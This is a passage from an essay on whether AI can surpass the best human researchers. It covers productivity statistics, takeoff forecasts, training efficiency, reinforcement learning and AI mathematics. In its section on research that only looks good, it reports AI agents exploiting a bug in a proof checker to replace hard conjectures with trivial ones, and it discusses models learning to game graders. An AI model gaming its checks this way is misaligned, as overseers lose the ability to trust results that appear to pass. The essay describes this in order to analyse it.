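Other questions have answers that would take too long to compute. In 1981 Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved that the time needed to find the best move in chess grows exponentially with the size of the board. For many other problems, mathematicians have only conjectured that no fast method exists. Genewein and colleagues mention that in 2026 AI models produced candidate refutations of one such conjecture, the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Some apparent limits may only reflect the methods people know. Even a proven limit applies only to perfect answers, and chess programs far surpass human players without playing perfectly.

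In chaotic systems such as the weather, small errors of measurement grow exponentially. If δ is the error at the start, Δ is the largest error a forecaster can accept and λ is the rate at which errors grow, the forecast is useful for a time

t = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ)

If errors doubled every two days, measurements a thousand times more accurate would extend the forecast by only about 20 days. The same limit would apply to a much more intelligent forecaster. Vlerick and Boudry add that if some events are truly random, not even a godlike mind could predict them, and that no observer in our position can see beyond the edge of the visible universe.

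Often the evidence needed to answer a question doesn't exist. Walker notes that AlphaFold works well for proteins made from the 20 or so amino acids that life on Earth uses. Meteorites contain hundreds of others, and nobody has the data to extend the system to those. Some evidence is permanently lost. The biologist Richard Lewontin wrote that "we cannot know" how human cognition evolved. He was probably too pessimistic, because geneticists have since recovered DNA from thousands of ancient people. But no amount of intelligence can recover what people said if their conversations left no trace.

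### What AI superiority would mean

If Chomsky is right, AI might discover theories that no human could understand, but only if its limits differed from ours. A language model that learned mostly from human writing may share many of our "admissible hypotheses". Fodor thought that every finite mind, whether or not it evolved, has thoughts it cannot think. If so, AI would have such limits too, and people might understand some things that it could not.

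If Deutsch is right, AI could surpass people only in degree. He told Carroll that future AI systems might think many times faster than people but could not understand anything that is in principle beyond people. Their advantages would be speed, memory and vast numbers. These advantages would be enough for the argument from selection, because speed counts towards research ability. If an AI needed a week to find a theory that would take people 10,000 years, it would be the better researcher even if people could understand the theory once someone explained it.

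The disagreement matters more for what people could do with the discoveries. On Deutsch's view, a patient enough teacher could explain any of them, though the explanation might take longer than a human lifetime. On Chomsky's view, people might have to use some theories without knowing which steps matter, as injured gorillas do with their technique for opening nuts.

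## How much room there is above the best human researchers

An AI might be a slightly better researcher than the best human or a vastly better one. Nobody can measure that margin before such a system exists, so forecasters estimate it indirectly. Some look at how much scientists differ from one another, some extend those differences past the best living researcher, and some add up the constraints on how a brain learns. The results may be measured in papers or citations, the value of an experiment, or the computation needed to learn something, so a figure of 50 from one method and 10,000 from another could both be right.

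### How widely scientists differ

William Shockley, who shared a Nobel Prize for the transistor and later became notorious for racist claims about intelligence, counted the publications of staff at large American laboratories. In *On the Statistics of Individual Variations of Productivity in Research Laboratories* (1957), he reported that some people published at least fifty times as fast as others, a far wider spread than in how fast people run a mile. He suggested that publishing a paper requires about eight abilities. A researcher has to think of a good problem, work on it, recognise a worthwhile result, know when to stop, write adequately, learn from criticism, decide to submit the paper and persist with the revisions. Since failure at any one of these can sink the paper, Shockley multiplied them:

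P = F₁ × F₂ × … × F₈

Here P is a person's output, which is the product of eight abilities, each written as F. Someone who is 50% better than a colleague at all eight will produce about 26 times as much (1.5⁸), although no single difference between them is remarkable.

The model also predicts how output varies across a laboratory. The logarithm of a product is a sum, and a sum of several independent quantities tends to follow a bell curve. Output itself should therefore have a long tail, with most people publishing little and a few publishing a great deal, as Shockley found. If the abilities are independent and being 50% better at one of them is one standard deviation, about one researcher in 430 would produce at least 26 times as much as the median.

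If Shockley was right that research output is the product of eight abilities, an AI system only 50% better than the best human at each would have 26 times the output. But a severe weakness in one ability could cancel most of the gains from the others. A system twice as good as the best human at seven of the abilities and a hundredth as good at the eighth would produce only 2⁷/100 = 1.28 times as much. The weak ability could easily be thinking of a good problem.

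However, a long tail does not prove that abilities multiply. Alfred Lotka had already found one in *The Frequency Distribution of Scientific Productivity* (1926). Among the chemists and physicists he counted, the number with n publications was roughly 1/n² of the number with one, so for every hundred people with a single paper there was about one with ten. Some of the people with one paper had presumably left research, which tells us little about their ability. And if each paper makes the next one easier to fund and publish, a long tail will develop even among people who started out equal.

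There is good evidence that this happens with research funding. *The Matthew Effect in Science Funding* (Thijs Bol and colleagues, 2018) compared young Dutch researchers who had narrowly won an early grant with others who had narrowly missed it. Reviewers had given the two groups almost the same scores, but over the next eight years the winners received more than twice as much funding.

Roberta Sinatra and colleagues tried to separate luck from lasting differences between scientists in *Quantifying the Evolution of Individual Scientific Impact* (2016). They followed the careers of 2,887 physicists and modelled the citations c that a paper received within ten years as

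c = Q × p

Q is specific to each scientist, and p is luck, which varies from paper to paper and follows the same distribution for everyone. In the study, a physicist's most cited paper was equally likely to be the first, the last or any in between. Q stayed fairly stable over a career, so physicists did not get better at producing hits with experience. They produced more hits when they published more.

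A stable Q could mean that some scientists consistently get more out of an idea, or that they work at famous universities, whose prestige lasts and attracts citations.

The economists Lorenz Ekerdt and Kai-Jie Wu argue in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research* that people with the greatest talent for research tend to enter it first, so the average ability of researchers falls as the profession expands. If so, counting researchers overstates how much research effort has grown. This matters for AI because hiring a thousand more physicists doesn't add a thousand people as good as the best one, whereas operators can copy an AI system.

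None of these studies includes anyone better than the best human, so they can't show directly how much room there is. But if the best scientists were close to a ceiling, we would expect many of them to be bunched near it, like the many people who play noughts and crosses perfectly. Scientific output shows no such bunching, though luck and prestige could hide it, so this is only modest evidence that the ceiling is some way above them.

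### Past the best researcher

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has estimated how far research ability could extend beyond the human range. Its *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) treats research taste as the main difference between good and mediocre AI researchers, and measures it by how much value a researcher gets from each experiment they choose to run. The forecasters assumed that the best researchers at a leading AI company get about 3.7 times as much value per experiment as the median researcher there.

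They placed those best researchers at the 99.9th percentile, which is 3.1 standard deviations above the median. For someone z standard deviations above the median, the value of each experiment is then

T = 3.7^(z/3.1)

Each standard deviation multiplies T by about 1.5. The project defines a "superintelligent AI researcher" as an AI whose lead over the best human is twice the best human's lead over the median. Such an AI is 9.3 standard deviations above the median, three times as far as the best human, so its T is 3.7³, or about 50.

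The figure of 50 compares the AI with the median researcher, but its advantage over the best human is only 3.7², or about 14. The 50 also isn't an estimate of the ceiling, because it follows from a milestone the forecasters chose, which was three times the distance from the median researcher to the best.

The result is very sensitive to the starting figure because the formula cubes it. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Eli Lifland raised his estimate from 3.7 to 4 after seeing a forthcoming test of research taste, Daniel Kokotajlo kept a very similar estimate, and Brendan Halstead chose 4.35. Those small changes move the milestone from 50 times the median to between 64 and 82 times. If the best researchers were only twice as good as the median, the milestone would be 8 times the median.

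The project checked the shape of the curve in a survey with only 12 responses. If the formula is right, each standard deviation should multiply the value of experiments by the same amount near the top of the human range as lower down. The forecasters compared the gain per standard deviation between the 90th percentile and the top with the gain between the median and the top. The typical ratio was 1.01 if they assumed the top person was the best of 1,000 researchers, and 0.95 if they assumed the best of 100. Both are close to the 1 that the formula predicts. But these were opinions about how much researchers differ, and one of the forecasters advised taking the results with "a huge grain of salt".

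Even a large and careful survey could have covered only the human range. A reader who had discussed the model with its creators commented on *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* that he had "no idea" whether someone nine standard deviations above the median could find research ideas 50 times better. One of the modellers replied that the full model includes limits that make taste grow more slowly than the formula implies, but defended the formula as a good approximation around the human range. Nine standard deviations is far outside that range, so the modeller conceded much of the reader's point.

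A simple example shows how the curve could bend. Suppose that one in ten of a median researcher's experiments succeeds, and that all successes are equally valuable. A researcher who is 3.7 times as good succeeds 37% of the time. Perfect foresight would raise the rate to 100%, which is ten times the median and far short of fifty. To exceed ten times, an AI would have to think of experiments worth more than any the median researcher would have considered. The best scientists sometimes do, so a figure of 50 isn't absurd.

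The starting figure could also be too low. The same reader pointed out that the best people in a laboratory set its direction, so they may contribute more than the model assumes. And the median researcher at a leading AI company was chosen from many applicants, so the gap between the median and the best is probably wider in the profession as a whole. The estimates come from people thinking about machine learning, where an experiment may finish overnight, and may not carry over to fields like ecology, where an experiment can take decades.

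The model has already performed poorly on events it was designed to forecast. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues inferred from outside estimates that AI was making AI progress 1.7 times as fast (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026). Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their forecast had given this less than a 4% chance. They now expect an AI that can replace the best human researchers at an AI company to arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. The model erred on the side of caution, but such a large error over three months makes it a weak guide to minds unlike any that have existed.

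### Constraints on a learning brain

In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden ask how much less computation a learner would need if it were free of the brain's constraints. They identify seven constraints and estimate the gain in training efficiency from escaping each one.

| Constraint | Possible gain | Basis for the estimate |
|---|---|---|
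| Too little data | 10 to 100,000 times | A calculation using a rule for language models |
| Irrelevant data | 3 to 10 times | The share of the day people spend in focused study |
| Poor data | 3 to 300 times | A guess, from the difference good teaching makes |
| Physical constraints on the brain | 3 to 100 times | A guess |
| Limits of human variation | 3 to 10 times | A guess, from genetic differences between people |
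| The brain's learning algorithm | 3 to 30 times | A guess |
| Coordination through language | 3 to 10 times | A guess |

Only the estimate for too little data involves much calculation. AI developers have found that a language model uses computation most efficiently when it is trained on about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) for each of its adjustable numbers. Davidson and Houlden treat the brain's 10¹⁴ or so connections as its adjustable numbers, and assume that a person takes in one piece of data per second for 30 years, or about 10⁹ pieces. By the rule for language models, the brain should have had 2 × 10¹⁵ pieces, two million times as many. A smaller network trained on more data could then reach the same level with about 30,000 times less computation.

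This argument makes two large assumptions. The first is that the rule, which describes one kind of artificial network, also applies to brains. Davidson and Houlden accept that the best balance for a brain might be completely different. The second is that a brain receives one piece of data per second, a figure that is close to arbitrary. Each eye sends the brain roughly 10 million bits a second, and counting every bit as a piece of data would imply that the brain has plenty of data. Still, the underlying idea that short lifespans limit what people can learn is reasonable, since a person who could study for a thousand years would probably know more than anyone does now.

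The estimate for irrelevant data is the easiest to accept. Someone training to be a machine-learning researcher studies for at most eight hours a day, and spends some of that time on subjects like history or poetry. The eight-hour limit alone accounts for a factor of three. Better data could help further, since few students have an outstanding teacher for every lesson and none has seen a demonstration of superhuman research. But the size of this effect is very uncertain, as the wide range of 3 to 300 shows.

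Davidson and Houlden point out that the brain is physically constrained, because signals take time to cross it and a connection between two neurons changes only in response to nearby activity. A training program can adjust every weight in a network according to that weight's effect on the final answer. Many AI models also use the same weights in several places at once, which a brain can't do. But computers have constraints too, such as the time it takes to fetch numbers from memory, and the brain has the advantage that its hardware and learning methods evolved together. Cannell argued that the brain's energy use is close to the physical limit. That claim is disputed, but resolving it wouldn't settle how much room there is above human researchers, because a brain could spend little energy on each signal and still learn wastefully.

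The estimate for human variation assumes that someone could combine all the genetic variants that raise intelligence and add more changes of the same kind. Davidson and Houlden think this might raise IQ by over 100 points. That would be nearly seven standard deviations above average, so this estimate has the same weakness as the AI Futures Project's curve.

One argument that AI could surpass the best human researchers is that evolution is a limited designer. For example, a nerve in the giraffe runs down the neck and back up again to end near where it began. This shows that evolution makes mistakes, but not whether correcting the brain's mistakes would help by a factor of 3 or 30. The small size of the human genome also limits the instructions for building a brain, whereas AI could write a far longer program. People also have to coordinate by talking and writing, while copies of an AI model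 could exchange their internal states directly. This would make a team of them better, but it has little to do with how efficiently one mind learns.

Multiplying the lower figures together gives

10 × 3⁶ = 7,290 ≈ 10⁴

and multiplying the upper ones gives

10⁵ × 10 × 300 × 100 × 10 × 30 × 10 = 9 × 10¹³ ≈ 10¹⁴

The total gain is therefore between 4 and 14 orders of magnitude. Davidson and Houlden thought the top of this range was extremely high and suspected that they had counted some gains twice, so they lowered it to 10. For example, the gains from better data and from more data overlap, because better lessons also reduce the number of lessons a student needs. The brain's connections respond only to nearby activity, which could have been counted both as a physical constraint and as a feature of its learning algorithm. Genetic variants that make some people more intelligent may also work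 by improving that same algorithm.

The extremes would be unlikely even without double counting, because they require all seven estimates to be at the same end of their ranges. If the gains were independent and every order of magnitude within each range were equally likely, the product would nearly always fall between 10⁶ and 10¹². But the ranges are mostly guesses, so a more precise calculation can't make the answer much more reliable.

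Past gains are a reason to be cautious about Davidson and Houlden's estimates. The largest gain in training efficiency they report is about a hundredfold in three years, for the language model GPT-2. Even their lowest estimate would be about 10,000-fold.

### Efficient learners and good researchers

A 10,000-fold gain in training efficiency means that a system could learn the same skill with a ten-thousandth of the computation, not that it would be 10,000 times better at research. For some skills, the gain would make no difference to the final result. A program that learned draughts 10,000 times more efficiently than today's could still do no better than draw against a perfect opponent.

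Davidson and Houlden assume that the first AI able to automate AI research will need about 10²⁸ operations to train, compared with 10²⁴ for a human's lifetime of learning. It would match human experts despite learning 10,000 times less efficiently, because its developers can use so much computation. Forethought estimates that better software could improve efficiency by about 12 orders of magnitude, but roughly the first five would only bring AI level with human learners.

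Greater efficiency lets a developer train a more capable model with the same computing power. Davidson and Houlden assume that each tenfold gain in efficiency would add as much capability as tenfold increases have in the recent past. The effective computation used to train AI has been growing about tenfold a year, so room for 4 to 10 orders of magnitude of improvement above human learning would amount to 4 to 10 years of progress at the recent rate. However, nobody knows whether capability will keep rising in the same way so far beyond the data.

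The AI Futures Project's forecasters object to a different part of the method. Davidson and Houlden convert all improvements in AI into an equivalent number of extra workers, which the forecasters consider a much less natural unit than research taste. The unit is awkward for describing a better mind, because if a problem defeats every ordinary physicist, it is unclear how many of them are worth one Einstein.

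### Better researchers and more researchers

Some advantages of digital systems would make each AI a better researcher, and others would provide more research of the same quality. Of the advantages that Genewein and colleagues list, a larger working memory would mainly improve quality, because someone who can relate ten variables at once may see a pattern that someone limited to four would miss. Copying would mainly increase quantity, because each copy of a mediocre chemist would be no better than the original.

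Speed and shared experience can increase both the amount of research and its quality. A chemist who thinks ten times faster gets through more work, but can also give a decision ten times as much thought in the same time, which can improve it just as extra time helps a chess program choose better moves. If copies of an AI pool what they learn, each soon has more knowledge than it could have gained alone, and all of them can use the lesson from one failed experiment.

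Much more is known about how much the quantity of AI work could grow. Genewein and colleagues estimate that better chips, greater investment and better algorithms together multiply effective computing power by about ten each year. If this continued for a decade, ten billion AI instances could run for each one that can run today, which is more than one for every person alive. Even if investment stopped growing, they expect the computing cost of a given task to fall at least fourfold a year. At that rate, a job that costs $1 billion now would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. These gains don't require AI to become more capable, although newer models may need more computation, which would offset part of the saving.

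Computing hardware also appears to be far from its physical limits. Forethought roughly estimates that chips could become about a million times more energy-efficient, and that the energy available on Earth could power perhaps 100,000 times as much computing as AI now uses.

*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* includes a guess by Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, that a millionfold increase in effective computing power might provide a thousand times as many copies, each thinking four times as fast and significantly more capable. For example, 30,000 AI researchers who each think at 30 times human speed would become 30 million who each think at 120 times human speed. Far more of the extra thinking comes from the added copies than from the added speed, but Davidson and Houlden's model treats extra speed as more useful than extra copies because researchers who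 work at the same time duplicate one another's efforts.

Quantity can partly replace quality when luck matters. In the model Sinatra and colleagues proposed, a scientist who writes more papers has more chances at a lucky one. If luck is log-normal, with a standard deviation of 1 in the natural logarithm (an invented figure), the best of 100,000 papers would typically have six to seven times the impact of the best of 100. A thousand copies of one researcher, who each wrote 100 papers, could therefore produce a best result that looked like the work of someone with more than six times the talent.

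This works only if the copies make different attempts and somebody can tell which one succeeded. A computer can pick the one correct proof out of 100,000 with very little computation. But somebody would have to judge 100,000 theories of consciousness, and a thousand times as many theories would make that harder.

There is therefore very likely enough room above the best human researchers to matter, even if no mind could have much better taste than they do. An AI that only equalled the best human in other respects would exceed that person's research ability if it thought several times faster, because research ability includes speed. Its operators could also run many copies of it, whereas hiring more people tends to lower their average ability. It is much less certain how much better a single mind could be at choosing problems and having ideas. The differences between scientists suggest that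 there is some room, since small improvements in several abilities can multiply, but the figures of 14 times the best human in taste and at least 10,000 times in training efficiency both depend mostly on judgement.

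## Whether AI can be trained for research as evolution never trained humans

The third premise of the argument from selection is that developers can train AI directly for research. They have a clear advantage over natural selection because they choose the target. But they can train towards a target only if they can measure progress, and nobody has found a good way to do that for much of science.

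### Evolution and training as searches

Evolution and AI training both improve a design through a long series of small changes, but each step of training uses far more information. Natural selection depends only on how many surviving offspring each individual has. Even if a person were equally likely to have any number from zero to seven, that number would carry only three bits of information (log₂ 8) about a whole life. Luck also affects the number, since a gifted tracker can die of malaria at twenty.

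Language models get feedback on every token of the text they learn from. A model typically has 50,000 to 100,000 tokens to choose from, so learning which one came next gives it at most about 16 bits of information, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*. The limit falls to about 11 bits once the model knows how common each token is. The training program also calculates how each weight contributed to the error, whereas a child's death doesn't show which of its genes, if any, contributed to it.

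Copying an AI model passes on much more information than a child inherits genetically from its parents. A model with 100 billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 200 gigabytes, which is over 200 times the size of the human genome. Genewein and colleagues add that people have recently become more capable mainly through culture, whereas developers can also change an AI system's basic design as fast as they can rewrite its code.

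### Evolution's much larger budget

Sceptics can object that evolution applied far more optimisation than any developer could afford. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), an attempt to work out how much computation it would take to train AI that transforms the economy, Ajeya Cotra estimated how much all the nervous systems in our ancestry had done. The first neurons appeared roughly 600 million years ago, or about 10¹⁶ seconds. She assumed that the typical ancestor had a nervous system like a nematode worm's, performing 10⁴ operations a second, and that 10²¹ such animals were alive at any time:

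10²¹ × 10⁴ × 10¹⁶ = 10⁴¹ operations

The largest training run in Epoch AI's records is Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. A forum post, *Model size scaling in 2023 2031*, estimates 1.3 × 10²⁷ for the largest models of 2026, though this is an outsider's guess. Evolution used about 10¹⁴ times as much computation as a run of that size. Training runs have been growing about fivefold a year, and at that rate would need another 20 years to match evolution.

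Cotra's estimate is very rough. In *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report* (2022), Nuño Sempere argues that it may be too low because rerunning evolution would require simulating the environment as well as the animals. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* collects some criticisms that the estimate is too low and others that it is too high. For example, Marius Hobbhahn argues that evolution searches inefficiently, which would mean that developers need less computation.

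Total computation is a poor guide to ability. AlphaStar beat professional players of the video game StarCraft, yet Cotra notes that DeepMind trained it with less computation than our ancestors' nervous systems did in one second. By that measure, it should have been about as capable as the earliest animals with neurons, which were probably like tiny jellyfish.

One reason is that evolution used computation inefficiently. Cotra points out that the number of worms depended on how many the habitat could feed, which was probably far more than an efficient search would need. Very little of the computation took place in minds that could do anything like research. If a million human ancestors (an invented figure) were alive at any time in the past two million years, and each brain did 10¹⁵ operations a second, they did about 6 × 10³⁴ operations in all, less than a millionth of evolution's total.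 That is still tens of millions of times more than the largest training run, but selection was acting on immunity, strength and fertility as well as thought.

AI also starts from human knowledge. A model doesn't have to rediscover geometry, because its training text includes Euclid and later work that improved on his. But evolution's larger budget may still give people an advantage in learning from little experience. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens, which Cotra equates to about a hundred lifetimes of reading.

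### From predicting text to solving problems

Training a model for research begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict human text, including scientific papers and computer code. If it gives the correct next token a probability p, its loss is

L = −log₂ p

A probability of one in eight gives a loss of three bits, and one in two gives a loss of one bit. To reduce the loss, the model has to learn facts, writing styles and common patterns of argument. At this stage it is trained to predict whatever people wrote, including their mistakes. Developers then train the model further on examples of instructions and good responses, so that it answers a question instead of continuing it with more questions.

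The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a program grades the results. For a mathematics problem, the model might write sixteen solutions, each thousands of tokens long. The program gives each a reward r, usually 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Training then makes the better attempts more probable and the worse ones less so. In a simple version, each weight w changes with each attempt by

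w ← w + η · (r − b) · ∂(log p)/∂w

Here p is the probability the model gave to that attempt, η is the step size, and b is the average reward for the problem. If four of the sixteen solutions are correct, b is 0.25, so each correct one counts for +0.75 and each wrong one for −0.25. If all sixteen are wrong, every r − b is zero and the model learns nothing. Developers therefore need many problems that the model solves some of the time.

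Reinforcement learning uses computation very inefficiently. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) explains that an attempt can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens and produce a single reward at the end, and that writing those tokens takes a model much more computation than reading them. The essay *Bits per sample* adds that the reward carries little information for most of training. If one attempt in a thousand succeeds, learning whether an attempt worked provides only about 0.01 bits on average. Natural selection is similar in that a long life produces only one number, the count of surviving offspring.

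But the number measures what the developers want. A proof checker's verdict concerns only whether the proof is right, whereas most of the information in a page of text concerns the choice of words. Pretraining has also taught the model to write plausible proofs, so reinforcement learning doesn't have to start from random symbols. Developers evidently think reinforcement learning is worth the expense. Genewein and colleagues report that over the past year the later stages of training have begun to use as much computation as pretraining, or more. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* concludes that OpenAI put as much of this later training as it could into a smaller model.

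### Work that no program can grade

A computer can check a proof or run a piece of code in seconds, and the result doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. Importance is harder to grade, because a statement like 7,431 + 2,918 = 10,349 has a correct proof but isn't worth publishing. Originality is no easier, because an idea may be new only because others saw it was useless and didn't pursue it.

Human judges aren't a reliable substitute. *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (Gong, Li and Zhou, 2026) cites an analysis of 48 studies in which reviewers' agreement averaged 0.17, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Slow feedback is another problem. Cotra estimated that, with the methods of 2020, training an AI that could transform the economy would take about 10³¹ operations if it could learn from tasks that gave feedback within minutes,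 and 10³⁸ if feedback typically took a year.

Gong and colleagues used journals' decisions as the training signal. They reduced published papers in eight social sciences to short pitches that gave the question and theory but not the methods or results. They trained small language models to predict which of four tiers of journal had published each paper. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time. The accuracy of the best model for each field ranged from 55% in public administration to 85.5% in psychology. In management, the best model scored 59.2%. A majority vote of journal editors and editorial board members scored 41.6%, and eleven leading AI models without the special training averaged 31.1%.

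The trained model had an advantage over the editors because it had learned from 4,479 examples of the exact labels it had to predict. Each pitch also received only about three expert ratings, so the majority vote reflected few opinions. Still, the result shows that journals' choices contain a pattern that a model can learn from the idea alone. It's less clear that this pattern reflects quality, since all the papers had been good enough to publish somewhere and a top journal may favour fashionable subjects. Most geologists rejected Alfred Wegener's theory of continental drift for about fifty years after he proposed it in 1912, and a model trained on the geology journals of 1930 would have learned to reject it too.

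Other researchers have used citations as the reward. Gong and colleagues object that citations take years to accumulate and depend partly on the journal's prestige and on whom the researchers know. A third approach is to train models to predict the results of experiments, and Gong and colleagues mention language models that do this better than experts for neuroscience studies. This seems the soundest of the three because it depends least on fashion, although journals prefer to publish positive results. But it rewards good forecasts, and an experiment is rarely worth running if everyone can forecast its result. A system would also have to learn which uncertain results would change what scientists believe.

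Developers can therefore train AI to write proofs and code in a way that evolution never trained humans. So far, they can train a model to predict which research scientific institutions will favour, but not to judge which research is important.

### The Abstraction Barrier

Even with a good score, a model that learned from human work might be unable to go far beyond it. Alexander Lerchner's version of this worry is that AI trained mainly on human writing can combine the concepts people already have but can't form fundamentally new ones. Genewein and colleagues call this hypothesis the Abstraction Barrier. Lerchner argues that computation alone can't produce such concepts, because something that experiences the world has to connect symbols with physical reality.

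Genewein and colleagues illustrate the barrier by imagining a modern model trained on as much text as today's models, but with only the scientific knowledge that existed before Isaac Newton. They think the model would be highly unlikely to reason its way to general relativity without calculus, universal gravitation or electromagnetism.

They are probably right, but no scholar of 1650 could have done it either. More than two centuries passed between Newton's theory of gravity and Einstein's, and physicists made many measurements in that time that the model would lack. The thought experiment compares one model with several generations of scientists. A fairer test would be to give the model Kepler's laws of planetary motion and Galileo's measurements of falling objects, and see whether it could arrive at Newton's theory. But far too little text survives from that period to train a modern model.

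The main question is whether new concepts have to come from contact with the world. Some clearly didn't. Italian mathematicians of the sixteenth century found the square roots of negative numbers while manipulating formulas for cubic equations, and learned to use them long before anyone could say what they were. The barrier therefore looks weakest in mathematics, where AI has already proved results that people had failed to prove, although a proof can be new without containing a new concept. The barrier is more plausible in a subject like biology, where somebody had to look through a microscope before anyone had the concept of a cell.

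Genewein and colleagues suggest that developers might overcome the barrier by training systems on raw measurements and letting them run experiments. They also suggest that groups of systems might surpass people even if individual systems didn't.

### How a model can outdo its teachers

Training a model to imitate human writing doesn't necessarily limit it to human ability, because predicting a text can be harder than writing it. Someone can multiply two large primes in a few minutes and write down the product followed by its factors. To predict those factors, a model would have to factor the product, which the writer never had to do. Similarly, a researcher writing a paper copies the results from a notebook, but a model has to predict them from the description of the experiment. Training may never produce a model that can do this, but human ability doesn't limit how high a model can score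 on prediction.

*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) showed that an imitator can surpass everyone it imitates. The researchers trained small language models to predict the next move in human chess games from Lichess. One model saw only games by players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300 and a third up to 1500. The models received neither the rules nor any reward for winning. The models trained on players rated up to 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. A player with that rating would score roughly 90% of the points against a player rated 1000, the highest rating in the first model's training data.

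The improvement came from a kind of majority vote. Suppose 40% of weak players find the best move in some position, and the rest are spread over six different blunders. A model that reproduces these frequencies also finds the best move 40% of the time. If developers lower the model's temperature setting, it almost always chooses its most probable move, so it rarely blunders in that position. Zhang and colleagues proved that, in the simplest case they studied, a model that merely reproduces the frequencies can't beat the best expert, since an average is never higher than the highest number in it.

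The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a player rated 1000 is like a 1500 player who makes random mistakes, but that a 1500 player isn't like a 2000 player who does the same. The stronger players' moves were also less varied, so a vote had less to correct. The researchers say the effect is not evidence that a model could find solutions a human expert couldn't.

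Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, studied the same effect with facts about fictional people and places. They simulated experts who each knew a fraction of the facts and were wrong about the rest, then trained a model on what the experts wrote. With 100 experts who each knew 20% of the facts, the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly. About 20 experts gave the right answer to each question, while the other 80 gave many different wrong ones, so the right answer was usually the most common.

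This works only if the experts make different mistakes. Real people often share a misconception, and then a vote confirms it. Abreu and colleagues found that a model can still do well if people write mostly about what they know, as when lawyers write most of the text about law. For two experts a and b, they proved that the model can beat both only if

average of (rₐ − r_b)(gₐ − g_b) > 0

Here r is how well each expert answers a question, and g is the share of the text on that question that the expert wrote. The average is positive when the better-informed expert tends to write more.

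A model can also combine facts that no single expert knows in full. If one expert knows that A leads to B and another knows that B leads to C, a model may infer that A leads to C. Don Swanson reasoned this way when he connected fish oil with Raynaud's syndrome. This kind of reasoning is the most promising for research because it can produce answers that nobody has given before.

None of these methods needs a score during training. But the researchers used chess ratings and a list of true facts to confirm that their models had improved, and a scientist with a new hypothesis has no such list. Majority voting is also better suited to removing mistakes than to making great discoveries, which usually begin as minority opinions.

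Self-play requires no human examples. AlphaGo Zero and its successor, AlphaZero, learned only from games against themselves, starting with a network that made poor guesses about good moves. A search program used those guesses to look several moves ahead and chose better moves than the network did alone. The network was then trained to pick those moves without searching and to predict who would win. The improved network made the next search better, and the cycle repeated until the programs played better than any human.

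Each turn of the cycle depends on the rules of the game, which determine what follows from a move and who has won. The program can therefore look ahead without playing a real opponent. Mathematics is similar, because a computer can check each step of a proof. In most sciences, though, a researcher has to run an experiment to find out what would happen. Without some such check, the cycle can make a model worse. Genewein and colleagues cite evidence that models stop improving, and may deteriorate, when they are trained repeatedly on their own unfiltered output.

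### What AI researchers expect

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from companies, universities and nonprofits. Fifteen of them distinguished having research ideas from executing them, and they often expected AI to find having ideas harder. Many said AI lacked creativity. Two thought the problem was validation instead, because a model can easily produce a thousand ideas but has to tell which are any good.

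One doctoral student argued that most research ideas are mediocre and a few are extremely valuable, and that models tend to learn what is typical of their data. If so, the majority vote that improved the chess models would hurt here, because it removes brilliant exceptions along with blunders. A researcher at a leading AI company was more hopeful and thought the key threshold was whether a model could rank its own answers, which models had only recently become able to do. Beyond that threshold, progress would no longer be limited by human time.

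The interviews took place in August and September 2025, so some of what participants said about current models is out of date. Only 25 of the 182 people invited took part, and they were not a random sample. Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automating AI research, while academics more often expected major obstacles. People at the companies see new systems first but also have reasons to be optimistic about their employers' products.

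### Research that only looks good

Training AI on a proxy for good research could produce work that scores well and is worth little. Suppose that an idea's score S is the sum of its true quality and an unrelated error, and that both follow bell curves centred on zero. The quality to expect from an idea with that score is

expected quality = S × q² / (q² + u²)

where q and u are the standard deviations of quality and error. If they are equal, half of a high score is illusory. Even so, the best-scoring of 1,000 ideas would typically be about 2.3 standard deviations above average in quality, compared with 3.2 if the score were perfect. A crude score can therefore still be useful for choosing among ideas that somebody produced without trying to please it.

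Reinforcement learning breaks that condition, because training strengthens whatever raises the score. It will tend to produce polish wherever polish is easier to produce than substance. If developers used a model like Gong and colleagues' as the grader, a system could learn to write pitches that resemble papers in leading journals. The grader receives no information about methods, so it would give full marks to a fascinating study that nobody could carry out.

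Automatic grading of proofs is safer only if the grader has no loopholes. Genewein and colleagues describe an experiment in which AI agents at a simulated conference had to prove increasingly hard conjectures. One agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one. The trick spread quickly to other agents, though some objected, tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott.

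Human scientists also learn to satisfy proxies for good research, and some try one analysis after another until a result looks significant. But a scientist may submit a few hundred papers in a career, while a training run can give a model millions of chances to find what gets past the grader.

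## AI results in mathematics and other work that can be checked

AI was likely to pass human researchers first in mathematics, because computers can check proofs, and it did so in 2026. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model, Claude. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, was the most famous open problem in mathematics.

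### The Riemann hypothesis

As Maier (2026) explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, the problem is about the zeros of the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers. The function begins as an infinite sum:

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

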